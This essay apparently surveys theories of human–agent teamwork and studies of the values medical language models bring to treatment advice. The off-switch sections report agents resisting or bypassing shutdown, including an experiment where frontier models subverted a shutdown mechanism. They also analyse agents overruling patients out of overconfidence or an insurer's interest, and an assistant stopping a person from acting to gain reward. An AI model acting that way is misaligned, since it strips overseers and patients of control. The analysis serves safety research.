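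In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) tried to explain why drivers who agree to travel as a convoy are a team, while drivers in ordinary traffic, who act at the same time and coordinate through signs and rules, are not. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), they had defined one agent's commitment by the conditions under which the agent may drop a goal. In a joint commitment, each member keeps the goal until the whole team knows that they have reached it, that they can't reach it, or that the reason for it no longer applies. A member who discovers one of these things alone has to tell the others. A convoy driver who turns off for home without telling the others breaks the commitment, even if she is right that the road ahead is closed.

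Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) point out in *On Acting Together* that this theory predicts which messages a team will need. Suppose a patient and an agent have agreed on watchful waiting to protect her independence, and a scan then shows that her illness is advancing fast. The agent would break the joint commitment if it quietly booked her in for treatment or quietly continued the check-ups. It has to tell her that the reason for waiting may no longer hold.

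Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's 1996 theory of SharedPlans requires more detail about the plan itself. Group members must agree on the steps, or at least on how to work out the missing ones. Each step needs someone who is able and committed to do it. Members must also intend that the others succeed, which gives them a reason to help and to avoid interfering with each other's plans. An agent that books all the patient's check-ups for mornings when nobody can drive her has done its own step but doesn't meet this last requirement.

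Both theories describe parties who have already decided to cooperate. *Formalizing Collaborative Decision-making and Practical Reasoning in Multi-agent Systems* (Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman, 2002) starts earlier, with self-interested agents that join a group only if they choose to. Its model has four stages: an agent facing a problem sees that others could help, a group forms, its members reason about what to do, and they negotiate a course of action. The members can reach agreement partly because of "social mental shaping", in which roles, relationships and other agents change what an agent believes, wants or prefers. The paper takes three conditions for truly shared activity from the philosopher Michael Bratman: the members respond to one another's attitudes and behaviour, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other in it.

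This model fits a clinic better in one respect, because it assumes that conflict will occur and that cooperation can fail at any stage. But "shaping" can mean either giving someone a good reason or pressuring someone who is tired and frightened, so a designer who used the model with patients would also need a test for manipulation.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022) report in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* that, after four decades of work, philosophers broadly agree that acting jointly requires some kind of shared intention, but agree on nothing beyond that. They suggest that trying to explain joint action through shared intention may be the reason for this disagreement, and turn to the notion of a collective goal. This notion may suit software better, since people can check what an agent's actions lead to more easily than whether it has intentions.

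Agents that share a goal can still do poorly when each has only part of the information. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of language-model agents to design a menu for a shared reward. Each agent saw only some of the ingredients and some descriptions of what the guests liked. Two copies of GPT-5.1 that had to confer earned 56% of the best possible reward, while one copy with all the information earned 91%. When the preferences were given as numbers, the scores were 96% and 97%, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in communicating loosely worded preferences. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' internal reasoning, so current systems may do better.

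### A game with one hidden goal

In most consultations, the patient knows something about her goal that the agent doesn't. An assistance game is a mathematical model of this situation, in which a person and an agent share one reward that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave its best-known definition. As *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) sets it out, the game consists of:

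- a set of states *S* that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the agent;
- the probability that a pair of actions leads from one state to each possible next state;
- a set of possible goals, one of which, θ, is the person's;
- a reward *r*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action, the agent's action and θ;
- starting probabilities for the states and goals, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

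Both players try to maximize the expected total reward, so the agent has a reason to treat everything the person does as evidence about θ.

Suppose a new patient has the same illness and the same three options as in the invented case, and the agent has to draft one plan for her. It starts out 40% confident that she has the first patient's weights, which put independence first, and 60% confident that she has the doctor's, which put longer life first. She then chooses her first appointment, either a home visit from an occupational therapist or a talk with a surgeon. In this example, 80% of patients who put independence first choose the home visit, compared with 30% of those who put longer life first.

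She chooses the home visit. By Bayes' rule, the agent's new belief that independence comes first is

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64.

| | Belief that independence comes first | Intensive treatment | Moderate treatment | Watchful waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she chooses | 40% | 54.6 | 61.9 | 57.2 |
| After she chooses the home visit | 64% | 48.4 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
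| If she had chosen the surgeon | 16% | 60.8 | 61.7 | 50.5 |

The last three columns give each option's expected total. Before her choice, the agent would have drafted a plan for moderate treatment. Now it drafts one for watchful waiting, although she has said nothing about treatment.

If she knows how the agent will interpret her choice, she has a reason to take that into account. Suppose she puts independence first, and the draft becomes her plan. The home visit leads to a plan worth 74 to her, and the surgeon to one worth 62.5. She should choose the home visit unless seeing the surgeon first is worth more than 11.5 points to her in itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when an agent is watching, this kind of teaching can be better than the behaviour that would be best for a person acting alone.

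They also show that solving the game amounts to solving a Markov decision process in which the decision-maker can't see the whole state. The agent has to plan for every belief it might come to hold, which quickly becomes too much to compute.

### Why would an agent let itself be stopped?

An agent that is sure of its goal has a reason to resist anyone who might switch it off, because it can't achieve that goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would do better to leave the switch alone. The agent in the paper can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its planned action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

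Suppose an agent is considering moving a patient's treatment forward by a month. It estimates a 70% chance that the change would be 10 points better for her and a 30% chance that it would be 15 points worse, for example because she would miss a family wedding. If the agent acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for her decision and she decides correctly, the change goes ahead only when it is good for her, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

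If the person always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting immediately or doing nothing. Let *U* be the action's value to her. Acting yields the expected value of *U*, doing nothing yields zero, and waiting yields the expected value of max(*U*, 0), which is at least as high as both. Waiting is strictly better whenever the agent believes the action could either help or harm her. The agent needs no built-in rule about obedience, because her decision gives it useful information.

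People make mistakes, however. If the patient gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 7 − 11.5*e*, which is better than acting at once as long as she is wrong less than about 39% of the time. If the agent is 98% sure that the change is good for her, acting is worth 9.5 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.1*e*. The agent should then act without waiting for her answer if she is wrong more than about 3% of the time, so an overconfident agent would overrule someone who is nearly always right.

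Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for an agent whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × (the person's responsiveness) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrides the agent's best guess).

Responsiveness here means the average rate at which a person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value to her rises. The more uncertain the agent is, the more reason it has to wait for her answer. If her answers are unrelated to the action's value, responsiveness is zero and the agent gains nothing by waiting. For example, a car taking a toddler to nursery alone shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

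An agent made as unsure as possible would be too unsure to pick a useful action to propose, so designers can't solve the problem that way. The loss grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from. The result also depends on the person being the only source of information about the goal. If the agent could learn the goal elsewhere, it might gain by disabling the switch, finding out, and then deciding for itself.

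For a patient, the most doubtful assumption is that she knows what the action is worth to her. She may know that she wants to stay at home without knowing whether earlier treatment would help. Her decision to stop the agent then reflects her fears or her information as well as her goal. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that an agent should also stay unsure of the person's condition and of how she sees the situation, and should preserve ways for her to correct, redirect or stop it. An explanation before she decides would also make her answer more informative.

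Later work changed the model of the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which chance sets the action's value and only the person knows it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this version treats an irrational person as someone who picks the worst option, and that its agent never learns her preferences. In their version, the agent learns from the preferences she reports, and she reasons as well as her abilities allow. They prove that an agent stays under the supervision of a fully rational person. It can stay under the supervision of an imperfectly rational person only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants.

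These theorems describe ideal agents that maximise value for the person, and today's language models may not behave like them. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. To prevent this, they propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority over the task. Who may give such an instruction in a clinic is a separate question.

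### Help with a goal the agent has never seen

Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. Both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

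A standard learning method mostly taught the assistant to do nothing, because most of its early moves were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search program uses those predictions to compare possible moves. With a simulated partner, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the partner's building actions from 200 to 158.

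Laidlaw and colleagues then tested a version of their assistant, AssistanceZero, with 16 people, who also built the same house alone, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the human and 1.7 for the imitator. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. If someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

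This is good evidence that an agent can help with a goal it has never seen. But the participants knew exactly what they wanted, because they could see the finished house as a transparent blueprint, and a wrong block is easy to remove. Many patients don't know exactly what they want, and some treatments are hard to reverse.

In the same work, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make learning easier by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They note that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from acting so that it could do the work instead. A health agent rewarded for every task it took over might leave a patient with less to do than she would like.

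### What can a learning agent guarantee?

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) presents the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. In each round of these games, the person has a goal and takes an action. The agent sees the action but not the goal, and responds. Both then see the reward.

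They measure success by assistance regret, which compares the reward the person and agent earned with what the best pair of fixed rules would have earned in hindsight. One rule tells the person what to do for each goal, and the other tells the agent how to respond to each action. Over *T* rounds, the new methods guarantee at least a fraction 1 − 1/*e* of that best total (about 63%, where *e* here is the constant 2.718), minus a shortfall that grows roughly as *T*<sup>3/4</sup>. If the person and agent start with a shared code that links sequences of the person's actions to ways of responding, the shortfall grows only as about √*T*. Leaving out constants, the shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds would be about 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it, out of a maximum reward of 1.

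The 63% guarantee is a minimum that holds even in the worst case. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

The person's goal may change from round to round, which makes the result more relevant to people with unstable preferences. But the sequence of goals must be fixed before the first round, so it can't depend on anything the agent does. When goals can respond to earlier rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an agent can learn. Patients' goals often change in this way. For example, a bad month on a drug can make someone care more about side effects.

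The guarantee also requires the person to follow one of the two algorithms, which no patient will do. A coach that made one suggestion every evening would need 27 years to reach 10,000 rounds. The theorems are therefore more useful for showing what is possible in principle than for predicting how a particular agent will perform.

### Teaching an agent in one move

A person sometimes can't correct an agent even when she acts perfectly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a block-building task in which the person and a robot each have one block left to place. One shape needs both blocks at the side. The other, taller shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

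Suppose the robot assumes the person acts as if she were alone, and starts with a 20% belief that she wants the side shape, which she does. She puts her block at the side. The robot expects this move every time if she wants the side shape, and half the time if she wants the tall one. Its belief rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three. That is still below a half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Putting her block on top instead would make the side shape impossible. Whenever the robot's starting belief in the side shape is below one in three, she cannot get that shape.

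The proposed robot assumes that the person is teaching it. Someone who wanted the tall shape would lose nothing by placing her block on top to make that clear, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants the side shape. It is certain of her goal after one move and places its own block correctly.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result if every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. The proof assumes that the person is perfectly rational. They checked the method by calculation on the block task, and they report no test with human participants.

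The method can backfire if people aren't teaching. People who want the tall shape but place their first block without thinking about signals will put it at the side half the time. With the same 20% starting belief, the robot that assumes people are teaching will misread all of these side placements and build the wrong shape for 40% of people. The simpler robot fails only the 20% who want the side shape.

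Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that others have raised this kind of concern. They reply that their robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong. That seems right for someone who has learned how the robot interprets her actions. A patient would first need to be told this, for example that if she books the home visit, the agent will begin with plans for staying at home.

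### When a choice says little about a goal

All these methods infer a goal from behaviour, so they depend on an accurate model of how people choose. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated people who maximised reward did not predict real builders well. After three minutes, the simulated people had finished about 80% of a house, while real people had finished 25%. The most useful models combined recordings of human play with some planning.

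In the example with the new patient, suppose she avoids the surgeon only because she has no one to drive her. If patients with either set of weights would then choose the home visit 80% of the time, her choice is no evidence about her weights, and the agent's belief should stay at 40%. But if she makes the same choice three times and the agent counts each one as evidence about her weights, its belief that she puts independence first rises to 93%. The agent may then be wrong, but because it is confident, it has the least incentive to let her stop it.

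Better data would help, and so would a model that leaves some probability for reasons its designers haven't thought of. The agent can also ask her why she chose the home visit, when the answer is worth the trouble.

Standard assistance games also assume that the patient can compare any two outcomes, but she may be unable to if she can't put all her goals on one scale. If she has to choose anyway, she may pick different options on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look irrational to the agent. This matters for the off switch because an agent that takes her answers to be random has less reason to wait for them. In the example about bringing treatment forward, it would value waiting at only 1.25 points, less than the 2.5 from acting at once. It would therefore bypass her because she had been made to choose between options she couldn't compare.

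One solution is to drop the assumption that a person's preferences are complete, meaning that she can compare any two options. She could then say that she can't compare them, and the agent would not treat this answer as a mistake. The agent would sometimes be left with several acceptable actions and no best one. If it has to act before she has settled on one, it could choose the action that is easiest to reverse.

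### Does the agent really share her reward?

An assistance game assumes that the person and the agent want the same thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that their model has no inherent misalignment and that trouble comes only from the difficulty of specifying the right reward. Critics can fairly object that this removes the conflict by definition. A hospital or insurer that pays for the agent may want it to save money. And when a patient and her family disagree, there is no single hidden goal to discover.

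Defenders can reply that the shared reward is a design target for what the agent should maximise, just as the law may require a trustee to act for a beneficiary without claiming that trustees are never tempted. Laidlaw and colleagues add that an assistant judged by the person's true goal has less reason to deceive her than one trained on her approval. That advantage depends on a training score that tracks her goal. A program can count the correct blocks in Minecraft, but there is no similar way to score a decision about treatment.

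The off-switch example shows how large a conflict of interest can be before an agent stops deferring. Suppose bringing treatment forward also saves the insurer money, and the agent's reward includes *c* points for that saving. Acting at once is now worth 2.5 + *c* to the agent. If the patient always decides correctly for herself, waiting is worth 0.7 × (10 + *c*). The agent does better by waiting as long as *c* is below 15, the harm that the change might do her. Above 15, it does better by acting without her, even though she never makes a mistake.

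A patient couldn't detect a value of 14 from this choice, because the agent would wait for her just as an agent with no such interest would. Someone would have to inspect the agent's reward, or test the agent on choices where the insurer had more to gain.

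## What values do medical language models bring to a decision?

Language models don't come with a written list of goals and weights, so researchers have to infer a model's values from its recommendations. A few words of instruction can change those recommendations. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy who has always been shorter than about 90% of boys his age. His growth hormone peaked at 8 in a test whose normal range starts at 10 in the United States but at 7 in many other countries. His short stature has no known genetic cause, and his bones aren't developing late. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections, probably for little or no extra height. The boy might think even two centimetres worth it, while his doctor, parents and insurer might each disagree.

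Yu and colleagues gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4 in three separate sessions, with a different role in each. As a hormone specialist writing to the insurer, it strongly recommended starting treatment as soon as possible. As the insurer's representative, it refused to pay. In the role of the boy's parents, it told him that his body was developing well and that treatment could carry unnecessary risks.

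These answers partly followed from the prompts, which assigned the "doctor" to ask for approval and the "parents" to discourage their son. So the letters show that GPT-4 would argue for whichever side it was given, but little about which side it would favour without such instructions. It is more worrying that GPT-4 interpreted the same evidence differently for different sides. The boy's bones were as mature as a typical 15-year-old's, which the doctor's letter treated as a sign that time for treatment was running out and the insurer's letter treated as a sign of normal growth. A parent who saw only one letter could easily mistake a value judgement for a medical fact.

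A language model makes recommendations even when it has no assigned role. Its default value orientation is the way it leans when nobody has stated what the patient prefers, for example toward aggressive treatment. Yu and colleagues trace such defaults to choices made throughout training. Developers select the text a model learns from, then hire people to write sample answers and rank the model's outputs. About 40 contractors did the writing and ranking for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4.

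Much simpler tools also depend on value judgements, including the choice to aim for accuracy. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting a standard formula for kidney function according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment made the formula more accurate, but major hospitals objected, partly because it could delay patients' access to transplants.

### Inferring weights from fifty dilemmas

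*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ValuePrism, an instrument that measures priorities from choices. It contains 50 invented cases, each with two medically reasonable actions, such as keeping a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will or discharging him. A language model drafted the cases from examples in the medical literature, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed. Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each case once.

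Every option has a tag for each of the four principles of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice). The tag is +1 if the option promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither.

ValuePrism uses the formula from the discrete choice experiment, but replaces differences in features such as extra years of life with differences between the two options' tags. Suppose that keeping the patient in hospital promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, that discharging him promotes autonomy, and that all the other tags are 0. The differences are then +1 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy. For a model with weights of 0.5 for beneficence and 0.8 for autonomy, the weighted differences add up to 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1, which gives a probability of about 25% that the model chooses to keep him in hospital. In practice, a program estimates the four weights by finding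 the values that best fit the model's choices in all 50 cases.

Chandak and colleagues then turn the weights into shares that add up to 100%, each proportional to exp(weight / 0.262). This magnifies differences. If the model's weights for nonmaleficence and justice were 0.5 and 0.3, autonomy would get a share of 56% and beneficence 18%, a ratio of about three to one, although their weights differ by a factor of only 1.6. The shares are useful for comparing one decision-maker with another, but not as exchange rates between goals.

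The physicians often disagreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.244, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Each model, however, usually gave the same answer each time it was asked about a case. Chandak and colleagues measured this variation with decision entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers split evenly. The physicians' median was 0.855, equivalent to an 18 to 7 split, while 11 of the 12 models had a median of zero. The models' answers were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most. Even when they were not told to choose, the models recommended one of the two options in about 99% of responses.

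That comparison is between one model answering ten times and 25 people answering once each. A single physician might also give the same answer ten times, since people in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues were mostly consistent even on hard pairs. It is fairer to compare how much priorities varied among the twelve models with how much they varied among the 25 physicians, and Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

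Eight of the twelve models had priorities within the range found among the physicians, with Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large the closest to the physicians' pooled profile. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a share of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% in the pooled profile. The paper's emphasis has shifted since an earlier version, from models that give autonomy too little weight towards what happens when one model advises many people.

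Falling within the physicians' range is a fairly easy test to pass. Each physician's profile is based on only 50 answers, so some of the spread between physicians is probably statistical noise, which widens the range. A second statistical method flagged the same four models and several others.

The profiles also depend on the tags. When eight physicians tagged the cases again, only six of the twelve models kept the same top principle, and only two kept the same order for all four. The ordering of models by their distance from the physicians changed much less. So there is decent evidence that GPT-5.2 was further than Gemini 3 Pro from this panel, but not that any particular model puts one principle first. The panel was a convenience sample, mostly from academic medical centres. OpenAI paid for part of the research.

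### The same advice for everyone

Suppose 1,000 patients face a dilemma on which physicians split 18 to 7. If each patient sees a different physician, about 720 will get one recommendation and 280 the other. If they all ask the same model, they will probably all get the same recommendation. Chandak and colleagues worry about this uniformity more than about any single model's profile, because they see no safeguard like a second opinion for patients who rely on a model. They also cite evidence that physicians' beliefs about treatment explain regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences do. A widely used model that leaned toward intervention might therefore raise spending, although they did not measure this.

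But variety among doctors doesn't help patients much if it's unrelated to what the patients want. Suppose the patients' preferences also divide 72% to 28%, and nobody asks about them. A patient who sees a random doctor gets the option she prefers with probability 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60%. A model that always recommends the majority's option suits 72% of patients, and one that always recommends the other option suits 28%. So one model could do better on average than a random doctor, but the same minority would get the wrong advice every time, even if they asked again. Asking patients what they want could do better than relying on either the model or a random doctor.

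Chandak and colleagues consider showing people answers from several models with different priorities. Someone would still have to choose the models and decide how to count their votes, and both choices are value judgements too. A patient might learn from such a panel that her question has more than one reasonable answer, but counting the models on each side would do little to help her work out which answer suits her.

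### Do models change their advice when patients state their values?

A model's default matters less if it changes as soon as a patient says what she wants. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this in a pilot with four models and two cases drawn from notes on patients covered by Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each model answered each case once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 stated preferences, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life, for a total of 104 trials. The models rated the aggressiveness of their own recommendations from 1 to 5.

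| | Default aggressiveness | Average shift in points | Shift as a share of four points | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 16% | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 27% | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 18% | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 13% | 5 of 8 |

Whenever a patient stated a preference, the models reported that they had acknowledged it. Basu contrasts this with the modest shifts of 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the four points between the ends of the scale. The paper's text also gives the shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which doesn't fit its own index. Those figures are about a quarter of 13% and 27%, so the shifts were probably divided by four twice.

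Even with the correct figures, it is hard to say whether the shifts are too small. Four of the 12 statements, such as wanting to hear every option, count toward the average but gave no reason to expect more or less aggressive treatment. A model that starts at 2 can fall by only one point, not four. Some advice also shouldn't change much, such as prompt tests for chest discomfort, which may be sensible whatever the patient values. Basu had no panel of clinicians to judge how far each recommendation should have moved.

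Gemini 3 Pro's rating rose by two points when the patient wanted to live as long as possible, but it did not change when the patient put quality of life first. An uneven response like this could harm the patient in the invented case, who cares most about independence.

The study is too small to show how any model behaves in general. Each model's default score is an average of two answers, and nobody checked the ratings the models gave themselves. GPT-5.2 rated its default advice 4 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, so a third case could have changed its average considerably. The models acknowledged the patient's preferences every time, but this also means little, because the prompt included an instruction to take preferences into account and a field for reporting that they had. A doctor who reads that a model has considered the patient's values should still check whether the recommendation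 changed.

Basu then tried six changes to the prompt, using only GPT-5.2 and the heart case, for another 78 trials.

| Change to the prompt | Average shift as a share of four points | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values before answering | 15% | 4 of 8 |
| Score each treatment in a decision matrix | 23% | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what would change if the patient held opposite values | 23% | 4 of 8 |
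| Study examples of how values should shift advice | 23% | 4 of 8 |
| Have a second model criticise the recommendation | 17% | 4 of 8 |
| Report its own default leanings first | 23% | 5 of 8 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the gain from 4 to 5 comes from a single statement. The second model could not have helped, because Basu recorded its criticism but never passed it back to the first. Basu concludes that prompts alone are unlikely to close the gap and that developers may need to change how they train models. Basu may be right, but one case is too little evidence to give up on prompts. The decision matrix seems especially worth testing again, since it makes the model break its advice into criteria that a person can check.

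### Who is said to be deciding

The values behind a model's advice may also vary with the person or body the prompt names as decision-maker. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (August 2026) gave 11 models 208 dilemmas and asked for a one-letter answer to each. In one, a 35-year-old woman with a worsening nervous system disease wants an experimental gene therapy. It might improve her walking, but it has left nearly as many patients permanently worse as it has helped. Her clinicians can agree to the therapy, which respects her autonomy, or recommend supportive care, which avoids the risk of harm.

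When justice was one of the two values in conflict, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, more often than any other principle. When they chose justice, it usually meant sharing resources equally, and less often giving priority to the greatest need. A single dose of gene therapy for a rare disease can cost more than two million dollars, so an equal split of the budget could leave a very sick child without treatment.

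The value the models chose depended strongly on who was making the decision. The association between value and decision-maker was 0.50 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 between value and model. Zhao and colleagues found that, in three GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was, and 3.7 times as high for a medical team. For beneficence, the figures were 4.2 and 3.5.

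Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias. If they are right, a hospital could alter a model's advice just by describing the decision as the committee's. But they did not give the models the same dilemma with different decision-makers. Committees appeared mostly in dilemmas about scarce resources, and 324 of the 357 GPT responses in which justice was an option came from committee cases. Since models usually preferred justice when they could choose it, they would have chosen autonomy less often in committee cases even if they had ignored the word "committee". A better test would change only the decision-maker in each dilemma.

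GPT-4.1 wrote the dilemmas, and no patients or doctors answered them for comparison, so the study can't show that models choose justice too often. Its finding that models are strikingly alike seems to conflict with the variety that Chandak and colleagues found. Part of the difference comes from the measures used. Cramér's V compares how often each model chose each value in total, so two models could have the same totals but disagree on many individual cases.

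### Labels for values

Patients currently have no easy way to learn any of this. Harvard Medical School's account of a 2025 conference describes physicians and patients as "operating in the dark" about the values in an AI system. The project behind the conference, Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare, proposed a label for these tools in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026. The label would show a tool's priorities, such as saving costs, respecting autonomy or treating aggressively, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* Isaac Kohane of Harvard led the *NEJM AI* paper and also co-authored ValuePrism and the rare-disease study.

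*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes how these "Values In the Model" labels would work. Patients, clinicians, insurers and others would help build a large library of clinical dilemmas, and their answers would serve as reference points. Testers would run each tool on the library and report which groups' majority choices it tends to match. Developers would state whether they had deliberately trained the tool to favour something, such as more interventions. The label would also distinguish values about money and scarce resources from values about one patient's care.

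For example, a 60-year-old man has lower back pain. A system tuned for a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI scan, while one tuned for an insurer recommends waiting, perhaps with physiotherapy. Both recommendations are defensible. Knowing how each system was tuned would give him a reason to ask what the scan could find and what waiting would risk.

The label would help less in the other example, in which a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses food supplements. Asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 47% of clinicians gave more emphasis to her autonomy and 53% to preventing harm. Fourteen language models were also divided. If the label showed only that a tool agrees with most clinicians, readers would not learn that nearly half disagree.

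A label also describes how a tool behaves in general, but a patient has to make one specific decision. The patient in the invented case might learn that a tool favors longer life, but not that watchful waiting ranks first under her own weights. That preference might not apply to her illness, since a model can recommend more aggressive treatment for heart disease than for cancer. It might also change with the next version, or with a sentence that the hospital adds to the instructions. And if physicians can't agree on how to tag the test cases, a label that ranks a tool's values may be more definite than the evidence supports.

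The proposal allows for some of this. Its supporters would renew the test cases periodically, because popular ones end up in training data. They also point to MEDLOG, a system that would record what tools do in real use. General labels seem most useful to a hospital choosing between tools. A patient would probably get more from a sentence beside the recommendation, such as "This ranking favours longer life. If independence matters more to you, watchful waiting comes first."

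### Should a model have a default at all?

It is hard to build a model that brings no values of its own. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* argues that no algorithm can be value neutral, much as McDougall argued about rankings of treatments. Giving every goal the same weight doesn't avoid the problem, because the ranking can still depend on how the designer groups the goals. In the invented case, equal weights for longer life, independence and low burden put watchful waiting first, with a total of 66.7 against 61.7 for moderate treatment. If the designer instead averages independence and low burden into one quality-of-life goal with the same weight as longer life, moderate treatment comes first with 61.3, and watchful waiting falls to last with 55.

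A default set of values is sometimes useful. An unconscious patient can't say how much each outcome matters to her, and a man at risk of blindness from giant cell arteritis should hear a plain recommendation to have the blood test. The case against defaults is strongest when the right choice depends on the patient's preferences and there is time to ask about them.

Chandak and colleagues draw on work by Sorensen and colleagues, who distinguish three ways for a model to reflect a variety of values. The first is to give answers in the same proportions as some population does. On a dilemma that splits physicians 18 to 7, the model would recommend one option 72% of the time and the other 28%. That could be useful for simulating a group of physicians, but a single patient would get a recommendation picked at random, regardless of what she wants.

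A model can instead present the whole range of reasonable answers. The models in ValuePrism did something like this in their explanations, which covered an average of 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides equally. But they then recommended one option, nearly always the same one, and a patient may remember only the recommendation. It would be more useful to explain which priorities support each option, though some patients would still feel abandoned if the model stopped there. Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include.

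The remaining possibility is for the model to weigh the options as the patient would. This seems the best aim for a preference-sensitive decision, because the recommendation can then reflect her own values. It isn't clear how well models can do this. Chandak and colleagues cite evidence that training instils tendencies that are hard to override, and Basu's models moved only part of the way. GPT-4 readily changed sides in Yu and colleagues' study, but their prompts told it which side to argue. If a patient can steer a model, an insurer can too, so she should be able to see any instructions that affect how it ranks her options.

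The patient's weights should change only how the treatments are ranked. GPT-4's letters about the boy's bones show that a model can slant the evidence to favor whoever it represents. One safeguard is a version of Shahar's scheme in which the model only estimates what each treatment would do, and an ordinary program combines the estimates with the patient's weights. The model's leanings could still affect its estimates, but anyone can test for this by requesting the estimates twice, once for a patient who wants to live as long as possible and once for a patient who puts independence first. If the expected survival with intensive treatment differs between the two answers, the patient's values have influenced the model's estimate.

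## Do people and agents decide better together?

A language model's medical estimates can be wrong even when the patient's values don't influence them. A doctor who reads the model's advice may catch a mistake, miss it, or overrule advice that was correct. Only experiments can show whether the doctor and the model do better together, and the answer depends on how the experimenters define "better".

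One measure of a decision is accuracy, meaning agreement with a reference answer such as a confirmed diagnosis or a specialist-approved list of steps. Another is goal concordance, meaning how well the chosen option fits the patient's goals. In the invented case, a doctor and an agent could forecast the illness perfectly and still choose intensive treatment for a patient who would rather keep her independence. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes an acceptable care plan as one that considers the patient's preferences, but the main trials of doctors working with language models measure only accuracy.

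If a doctor with an agent makes better decisions than a doctor without one, the doctor has a reason to use the agent. But this comparison doesn't show that the doctor adds anything, because the agent might have done as well or better by itself.

### Four trials with physicians

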